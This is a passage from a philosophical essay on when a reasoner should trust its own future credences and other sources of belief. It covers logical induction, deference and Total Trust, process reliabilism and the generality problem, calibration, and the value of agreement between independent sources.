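For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price converges to 0.5, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. If the sentences use 0.8 instead, the price converges to 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how confident you are that at 10 am tomorrow you will give this very claim a credence below 0.8. Becoming sure that the claim is true would make it false, because your credence would be above 0.8, and becoming sure that it is false would likewise make it true.

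Now suppose a sentence is true exactly when its price on some *later* day is below 0.5. If the later price is 0.49, the sentence is true, so any agent that understands it should have credence 1 today, conditional on that price, but reflection would require 0.49. If the later price is 0.5, the sentence is false, so the credence should be 0, but reflection would require 0.5. The same conflict arises at every possible price.

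The exact version of the theorem avoids this by making the condition gradual. It gives each later price a weight that rises from 0 at $p$ to 1 slightly above $p$, instead of counting every price above $p$ fully and every other price not at all. The inductor can then treat exact and approximate suppositions differently. Given that the later price will be *exactly* 0.5, it should give the self-referential sentence a very low credence. Given only that the price will be extremely close to 0.5, its credence should be about 0.5, because it can't predict which side the price will be on. The average is unaffected, because the inductor expects a later price near 0.5 and gives the sentence a credence of about 0.5.

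### Whose work is it?

Demski replied to the commenter that logical induction seems to deal with all three complaints. A virtuous epistemic process is a logical inductor, the inductor's future beliefs come from its algorithm, and the inductor has a model of itself. It also avoids Dutch books without having to identify them in advance.

The commenter thought that might well be right, but wanted to know how much radical probabilism itself contributed. In the commenter's view, Dutch book arguments only leave the problem to whoever designs the agent, and we think it fair to test an agent against every efficient trader only because we already have an algorithm that passes the test. The commenter asked why we shouldn't drop the bets and consider directly what an agent could realistically know.

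Demski answered that the criterion came first and the algorithm followed soon after. Without the criterion, the algorithm's good properties would be a disorganized list. The 2016 paper supports this. Garrabrant and colleagues collect seventeen features people have wanted in a theory of reasoning under mathematical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm only to be computable and hard to exploit, and ten more of the features followed from those two.

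This is a good defence of betting arguments, but it doesn't show that the result comes from radical probabilism. Jeffrey's theory includes neither a deductive process nor a limit on the bookie's computing time, and an agent can satisfy it with far less structure than a logical inductor has. Demski largely accepts this, and calls radical probabilism a "gateway drug" for logical induction. Demski also concedes that it was inconsistent to present radical probabilism as a pure generalization of Bayesianism while deriving new requirements from it, such as that credences must eventually settle down.

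### What produces the sequence?

The first of the three complaints was that the radical probabilist trusts $P_1, P_2, P_3$ and so on without saying where they come from. This complaint no longer applies to an agent that runs the algorithm, because a deductive process, a list of traders and an order in which to search for prices together determine every credence the algorithm produces on every day.

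The logical induction criterion alone doesn't specify where updates come from. Many different markets satisfy it, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market remains a logical inductor if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days. Suppose a drug scrambles an inductor's credences for one night. The full sequence of credences still satisfies the criterion, and the theorems about trust still hold for it, because they concern only the long run. To identify the scrambled night as a disruption, we have to compare that night's credences with what the algorithm that was supposed to be running would have produced.

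We can't make that comparison for people, because nobody has written down the algorithm that good human reasoning follows or shown that a brain is anything like a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical even for a computer, with "abysmal runtime". They also prove that no computable rule gives, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price will stay within a chosen distance of 1. Someone could use such a rule to work out which sentences are provable, which no program can do in general. So the inductor's self-trust will eventually be justified, but nobody can calculate in general when.

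### Which machine is it?

The second complaint was that the trusted sequence still needs bridging laws to connect it to brains or machines. Logical induction makes some progress on this. Suppose a ticket pays the price that the algorithm gives X on day 200. A bookie with enough computing power can settle it by running the algorithm, without scanning a brain or machine or judging what counts as good reasoning. This description is checkable, like the earlier physical one, and justifies trust, like the earlier normative one, at least in the long run.

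But it describes a mathematical function, and the agent will trade at the prices its hardware displays. Suppose the correct price on day 200 is 0.6, but a cosmic ray has flipped a bit and the machine displays 0.9. The ticket pays 60p, while the machine buys and sells tickets on X for 90p, so the bookie's trick no longer works. A comment under Demski's *Radical Probabilism* makes the same distinction. An inductor comes to trust itself as mathematically defined, but it doesn't trust what its computer will believe tomorrow in the same way.

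An inductor could learn about its hardware, since Garrabrant and colleagues show that one can also learn from observations if someone supplies them as extra sentences. It could then use the failure rate of similar machines to estimate how often its own display will be wrong. But its confidence in its computer would rest on a track record, as with any other instrument, and not on the theorem. It would also need an interpretation map that specifies which physical states of the machine count as which prices. An engineer can supply that map for a computer, but the second complaint remains almost entirely unanswered for a brain.

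### Does it know the algorithm is itself?

Logical induction does best against the third complaint, that checking for Dutch books requires an agent to identify the future members of its own sequence. The inductor can name each of its future prices in a sentence of arithmetic without knowing what the price will be. The commenter later explained that an agent avoids Dutch books without knowing where they are if it never does anything that looks like searching for them, as with the agent that treats everything as independent and never learns. A logical inductor does search, in a sense, since it considers more and more possible traders and sets prices that keep them from exploiting it.

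The commenter also objected that an inductor can reason about a program that we know to be its own source code, and come to believe that the program gives reliable results, without knowing that the program is its own or even that anyone is running it. It would come to trust the program the same way it comes to trust other logical inductors. The hospital patient lacked a similar self-locating belief when he had opinions about whoever was in bed 4 without knowing that he was in it.

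Demski agreed that this is a philosophical problem and said it had taken some thought, but didn't see it as a reason to stop. Demski regards the inductor as a well-defined mathematical entity, and its beliefs about itself as logical statements that refer to that entity. Demski was willing to set aside for now the question of whether they *really* refer to it, and didn't think the disagreement with the commenter depended on the answer. The commenter hadn't meant to suggest that it did, and agreed that inductors seem to carry out a virtuous epistemic process whether or not they understand that they do. The commenter added that whether it was all right to set the question aside depended on what one wanted to do next.

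The mathematics works without saying where the updates come from. We excused the patient in bed 4 because the bookie knew something he didn't, but an inductor has no such excuse under the criterion. Some efficient traders happen to contain the inductor's source code, and they can bet on its later prices. To keep them from exploiting it, the inductor has to bring its current prices into line with its future ones, even if it never learns that those prices are its own.

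But an agent deciding whether to follow its own later opinion must also believe that the machine in front of it is running the algorithm, and that tomorrow's output will be its own opinion. No theorem about the function can prove either of these.

### What an inductor has to take on trust

According to a comment under *Radical Probabilism*, "virtuous" must mean more than "satisfies the criterion", because one inductor can't always defer to another that has thought for longer. Two inductors will come to trust each other on questions where they get enough feedback, though the comment relies on an unpublished theorem for that. But some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms. An inductor's credence in such a sentence settles strictly between 0 and 1, and two inductors with different lists of traders might settle at 0.3 and 0.6. The deductive process will never show that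 either is wrong, so the first has no reason to defer to the second on that sentence, however much longer the second has thought.

An inductor also has to take its deductive process as given from the start. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper about logical induction, describes the process as a theorem prover for a "trusted" theory. When the process releases a sentence, the inductor doesn't have to become certain of it that day, but the release immediately fixes the value of the traders' tickets, and the price has to approach 1 in the limit. Any observations come in through the same process. So a radical probabilist who adopts logical induction avoids sudden certainty but still has a source they can't overrule.

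Suppose someone tampers with the process so that it lists "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" when the digit is something else. Traders that bet on the right digit lose money, and the price of the false sentence rises as a true sentence's would. If the process later also releases the correct digit, along with the statement that the digit can't be both, no assignment of true and false fits everything it has released. With no such assignment in which to value a trader's bets, no trader counts as exploiting the market, and any prices satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor can learn to recognize *other* inconsistent theories long before anyone has derived a contradiction from them, but only if the process that settles its own bets is consistent.

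## What could make a source of belief worth trusting?

A logical inductor has to rely on the process that settles its bets, and no theorem shows that this process is trustworthy. People rely on their eyes, memories, advisers and instruments in much the same way. Most of us think these sources deserve at least some trust and tea leaves deserve none, but it is hard to say why.

### Letting someone else decide

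Perhaps a source is worth trusting, for a given agent, if the agent's present credences defer to it. Let $P$ be the agent's credences and $Q$ an adviser's. The agent defers to the adviser about X if

$$P(X \mid Q(X)=r) = r$$

for every credence $r$ that the adviser might have. This is the reflection formula, with the adviser in place of the agent's future self.

The formula is too strict for some good advisers. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call an adviser "modest" if she isn't certain that her own opinions are the ones to defer to. Suppose an appraiser examines a scarf that you think is equally likely to be silk or rayon. You know that her credence in silk will be 0.9 if it is silk and 0.2 if it is rayon. But she can't tell exactly how confident she is, and when her credence is 0.9, she thinks there is a 0.1 chance that it is really 0.2. If you suppose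 that her credence is 0.9, you should be certain that the scarf is silk. The formula requires your credence to be 0.9 instead, so you don't count as deferring to her, even though she is a much better judge than you are.

One popular repair is too weak. On this repair, we adopt the credences that she *would* have if she learned exactly what her credences were. Suppose an appraiser's credence in silk is 0.2 when the scarf is silk and 0.8 when it is rayon. She would also become certain of the truth if she learned her own credence, so she passes the new test, but anyone who let her choose their bets would lose every time.

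Dorst and colleagues propose instead that you defer to an adviser if, for any decision, you expect to do at least as well by letting her credences settle it as by using your own. Suppose you can bet £1 at even odds on silk or on rayon. On your own, you expect to break even, whereas the first appraiser will always pick the winning side. They prove that this attitude is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

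$$E_P[V \mid E_Q[V] \geq t] \geq t.$$

Here $V$ is any uncertain quantity, such as the scarf's resale value, and $t$ is any number. If you suppose that the adviser's estimate of $V$ is at least $t$, your own estimate should be at least $t$ too.

You expect the appraiser's credence in silk to be $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$, but your own is 0.5. If the appraiser were you tomorrow, you would violate the martingale condition, yet, surprisingly, you would be right to wait before deciding. The earlier argument from the value of information to reflection relied on the assumption that agents will know their own later credences. A bookie who trades at whatever credence you come to have can still make 5p from you. But Dorst and colleagues show that he can't guarantee a profit if he has to fix the terms of every bet in advance, and they doubt that losing on bets priced at your later credence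 shows irrationality.

Trust can also be limited to certain questions. You may defer to a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out your old bananas. For a single question, Total Trust can be weaker than the deference formula even if the adviser knows what her own probabilities are. In an example from the forum post *Local Trust*, Alice is overconfident when she is 75% sure of something, but you never expect to do worse by letting her choose, whatever the stakes.

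The tea-leaf reader, whose readings passed the value test for learning, can satisfy Total Trust too, which is a problem for this whole approach. The condition describes what it is to trust a source but gives no reason to trust one. One can reply that deference isn't blind, since anyone who defers to the appraiser has detailed opinions about how her credences vary with the truth, and those opinions can change if she starts calling rayon scarves silk. But how much they change depends on the agent's other credences. A tea-leaf reader may explain away every predicted collapse that fails to happen. To call that a mistake, we need some fact about tea leaves that doesn't depend on the reader's opinion of them.

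### How often a process gets things right

Alvin Goldman proposed an answer in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979). According to his process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Wishful thinking and guesswork often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning usually don't. Tang (2025) argues in *Ramsey's Reliabilism* that Frank Ramsey anticipated the idea, for degrees of belief as well as plain belief.

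It isn't obvious how to extend reliability to degrees of belief, because a credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false. Dunn (2014), in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, rejects measuring a process by how close its credences come to the truth on average. Suppose a birdwatcher who sees a blue patch in a tree is 95% confident that it is a blue jay, and is right 95% of the time. When she sees a red patch, she is 70% confident that it is a cardinal, and is right 70% of the time, because some red patches are berries. She seems equally good at both. A second birdwatcher sees the same blue patches but is only 60% confident of a jay.

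| | Credence | How often the bird is there | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue patch, first birdwatcher | 0.95 | 95% | 0.0475 |
| Red patch, first birdwatcher | 0.70 | 70% | 0.21 |
| Blue patch, second birdwatcher | 0.60 | 95% | 0.17 |

The second birdwatcher's credence about jays is plainly too low, but it has a smaller average error than the first birdwatcher's credence about cardinals, which is exactly right. Dunn concludes that a reliable process is one whose credences match how often the propositions are true. Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, gets a similar result by looking at a credence's *ground*, meaning whatever the agent actually relied on in forming it. A credence of 0.7 is justified if its ground makes the proposition about 70% likely.

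Pettigrew (2018), in *What is justified credence?*, objects that neither account explains why anyone should want credences like these. He starts from accuracy and calls a credence justified if no other credence would have noticeably better expected accuracy, given the same ground. For the usual measures of accuracy, this leads to Tang's condition. It also explains the birdwatcher example, since 0.7 is the best possible credence for someone who sees only a red patch, whereas 0.6 is a poor response to a blue one.

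Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, applies a similar test to updates. He scores an updating process by the average accuracy of the credences it produces across situations like the agent's own, then compares that score with that of the best process the agent can use. If conditionalization is too hard to compute, the best available process may be a rule of thumb that departs from it. This should appeal to a radical probabilist, since it could justify a fluid update even if the agent hadn't planned it.

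### Which process was it?

All these accounts need a success rate, but a single glance doesn't have one because it happens only once. Only a *type* of process can succeed 70% of the time, and every event belongs to many types. Conee and Feldman (1998) argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that reliabilists have no principled way to pick the right type.

Take the shopper's glance at the cloth, with some invented success rates:

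| Type of process | How often its colour judgments are right |
|---|---|
| Vision | 95% |
| Vision in dim light | 75% |
| This shopper's vision of green in dim light | 60% |

The glance is an instance of all three types. The shopper should be 95% confident that the cloth is green if we go by the first row, but only 60% confident if we go by the last. We could narrow the type further, to only this glance at this cloth. Its success rate would then be 100% if the cloth is green and 0% if it isn't. Using types this narrow would justify certainty in every true belief, including lucky guesses.

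Conee and Feldman think psychologists can't tell reliabilists which type is the real one, because there are too many real ones. Someone who recognizes a maple by its leaves is using an ability to recognize maples, which is part of a broader ability to tell trees apart by leaf shape, which is part of a still broader ability. All of these abilities are at work in the same event.

Defining types of belief-forming process very narrowly also gives strange results. In one of Conee and Feldman's examples, Smith sees a leaf and recognizes the tree as an elm because she knows what elm leaves look like. Jones believes that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on the same leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves with exactly those notches, the narrow type of process that leads from seeing such a leaf to believing the tree is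 an elm never produces a false belief, so Jones's belief comes out as well justified as Smith's.

Reliabilists face the same difficulty that the bookie and the agent had in describing a future belief. They want a description that picks out something physical and also gives a reason to trust it. They can't choose the type "belief based on adequate evidence", because reliability was supposed to explain what makes evidence adequate. But if they use only the physical facts about light, retinas and nerves, those facts fit every row of the table.

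Pettigrew adopts a solution from Juan Comesaña, on which the relevant type is always "forming this credence on this ground". He points out that every theory of justification needs grounds anyway, since two people can have the same evidence and the same belief while one is relying on wishful thinking. This greatly narrows the possible types, but it doesn't obviously help with Jones, whose ground, a leaf with 54 notches, really does indicate an elm. The success rate also needs a reference class. Tang understands the probability of X given a ground as, roughly, how often propositions *like* X would be true when someone has a ground *like* that one, so we still have to decide which cases are similar enough to count.

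Michael Bishop replies that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, not just reliabilism. Anyone who defends a belief by saying "I saw it, and my eyes are good" has also picked a type. He may well be right, and if so the problem is no reason to prefer another theory, but the shopper still has to choose between 0.95 and 0.60.

### What a good record shows

People often judge a source by its record. A source is *calibrated* if, for each $x$, a proportion $x$ of the propositions it gives probability $x$ turn out to be true. If a calibrated forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it will rain on about seventy of them.

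Calibration alone is a weak test. Suppose a machine prints alternating digits, 010101 and so on. A source that always gives probability 0.5 to a 1 is perfectly calibrated, because half the digits are 1s, but it doesn't help anyone predict the next digit. A source that follows the pattern, giving 0, 1, 0, 1, is also perfectly calibrated, and it is right every time. The first source has an average squared error of 0.25, and the second has an error of 0. Pettigrew adds that if an agent has credences only in a proposition and its negation, credences of 0.5 in each are guaranteed to be calibrated, while credences of 0.99 in the proposition and 0.01 in its negation are not calibrated even if the proposition is true.

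We could also require the source to be calibrated separately on the odd-numbered and even-numbered digits. The source that always gives 0.5 fails this test. But any record contains endlessly many subsets, and only a source that is always certain and right could be calibrated on all of them. So we have to decide which subsets matter, much as the reliabilist had to decide between "vision" and "vision in dim light". Logical inductors, which learn to trust themselves in the long run, have to deal only with patterns that an efficient trader could exploit.

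A perfect record also doesn't by itself support any conclusion about the next forecast. Suppose a forecaster has been right eight times out of eight, and two coherent observers conditionalize on that record. One began by thinking that every long-run success rate was equally likely, and now gives the next forecast a probability of $9/10$ of being right. The other was sure from the start that exactly ten of the forecaster's first twenty forecasts would be right, with every order equally likely. That leaves two right forecasts among the remaining twelve, so this observer's probability is $2/12$, or about 0.17.

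The second observer resembles Ira, an imaginary character in Beddor's paper who becomes *less* confident that the next emerald will be green with each green one he sees. For similar reasons, Schwarz doubts that coherence alone solves the problem of induction. Conditionalization, like most of the weaker rules Jeffrey allows, preserves an agent's existing views about how the past bears on the future.

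A track record supports trust in a source only in combination with an assumption that the record didn't supply. This is true of all learning from experience, since without some tendency to expect more of the same, we couldn't learn about emeralds or forecasters. An observer who considers many stable success rates possible will still come to trust a good source fairly quickly.

### The trained eye

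Jeffrey's own model of a good source is a skilled observer, like the listener who recognizes Gielgud's voice but can't say how.

Suppose a pathologist examines a tissue sample. Before she looks, her odds that the tumour is malignant are 1 to 4, and afterwards they are 3 to 2, which is a credence of 0.6. She can't list the features that changed her mind. The surgeon's odds were already 1 to 1 because of a family history that the pathologist doesn't know about. If the surgeon adopts the pathologist's 0.6, that ignores the family history. It is better to treat the pathologist's examination as virtual evidence. Her odds rose by a factor of 6, so the surgeon's should too, which makes them 6 to 1, or a credence of about 0.86, provided that the family history affects how the sample looks only through whether the tumour is malignant.

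But a tea-leaf reader can also announce a factor of 6, and can't explain it either. What entitles the surgeon to treat the two differently?

The obvious answer is training. The pathologist has judged thousands of samples and later learned from operations and patients' outcomes whether she was right. This feedback has trained her eye to pick out features that accompany malignancy. Practice couldn't make the tea-leaf reader's predictions reliable, because nothing in the cup varies with share prices.

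I think this answer is right, but it appeals to reliability and to a record, so trained judgment isn't a separate reason for trust.

Training can make a source reliable without anyone writing down a rule. It also helps with two of the earlier difficulties. It explains why past success should continue, since the observer applies the same acquired skill to the same sort of sample. And a skilled observer often knows which cases she is good at. Faced with a badly stained slide, the pathologist may report a factor close to 1, which settles in practice a question about types that reliabilists can't settle in general.

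A pathologist's sense of her own limits also needs training. If she never hears what happened to her patients, she can grow more confident every year without getting any better, and this may feel to her much the same as improving.

### Checking one source against another

The surgeon trusts the pathologist because the pathologist's findings agreed with later results. But someone had to see, remember and write down those results, so the surgeon is also trusting other people's eyes, memories and records. We could check those too, but only by using further sources, because nobody can set all their sources aside and compare them directly with the world.

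Some circular checks are clearly worthless. If a shopper judges the colors of ten cloths at a glance, then checks those judgments against the same ten glances, the score will be ten out of ten however bad the light was. Taking the cloths outside is a much better test because it could give a different answer, though it still relies on the shopper's eyes.

Foundationalists hold that the checking can stop because some sources deserve trust without support from others. Descartes hoped to establish this by argument alone. Beddor doubts that such arguments succeed, and compares them to modern attempts to find the one correct prior by pure reflection. Reliabilism offers a different kind of foundation. If vision is reliable, it can justify beliefs even if nobody has shown that it is. Beddor says the same of priors that favour induction, as long as the agent lives in a world where induction works.

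The standard objection to reliabilism compares two people who trust their senses in exactly the same way. In Beddor's version, Gwen lives in an ordinary world, and Ben lives in one where a demon makes appearances misleading. It seems harsh to say that only Gwen's beliefs are justified. Reliabilists can answer that Ben is blameless though unjustified, or that we should judge his senses by how they would perform in normal conditions. Either answer may be correct about justification, but neither helps Gwen and Ben decide what to trust, because they can't tell which of them is in the ordinary world.

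Jeffrey rejected certain foundations for belief, but a foundationalist doesn't need certainty. A shopper could begin with credence 0.8 that their eyes are reliable, with nothing to support it, and lower it if relying on them went badly. Jeffrey would resist giving this starting credence a status that other judgments lack. On his view, judgments depend on other judgments, and no source is more basic than the others.

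That is an anti-foundationalist position, and its usual difficulty is that a set of beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still absurd. In Beddor's example, Ira is certain that the moon is made of green cheese, and all his other opinions fit with this. An anti-foundationalist can reply that agreement between sources that might have disagreed is worth more than mere consistency. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much more.

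Suppose the shopper gives credence 0.5 to their own eyes being good and, independently, 0.5 to a borrowed colour meter being good. A good source is right nine times in ten about whether a cloth is green, and a bad one is right half the time, at random. The two sources agree about a cloth with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ if both are good, and with probability 0.5 otherwise. After they agree about ten cloths in a row, the shopper's credence that both are good rises from 0.25 to about 0.98. The shopper didn't have to trust one source before using it to check the other, and began with only an even chance that each was good.

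But this calculation left out faults that the eye and the meter might share. Suppose the shopper had also given credence 0.05 to the possibility that the shop's lamps distort what both register in the same way, so that the two always agree. After ten agreements, that possibility would have a credence of about 0.60, and the credence that both sources are good would be only about 0.39. The shopper could find out more by looking at a few of the cloths in daylight, if they trust what they see there.
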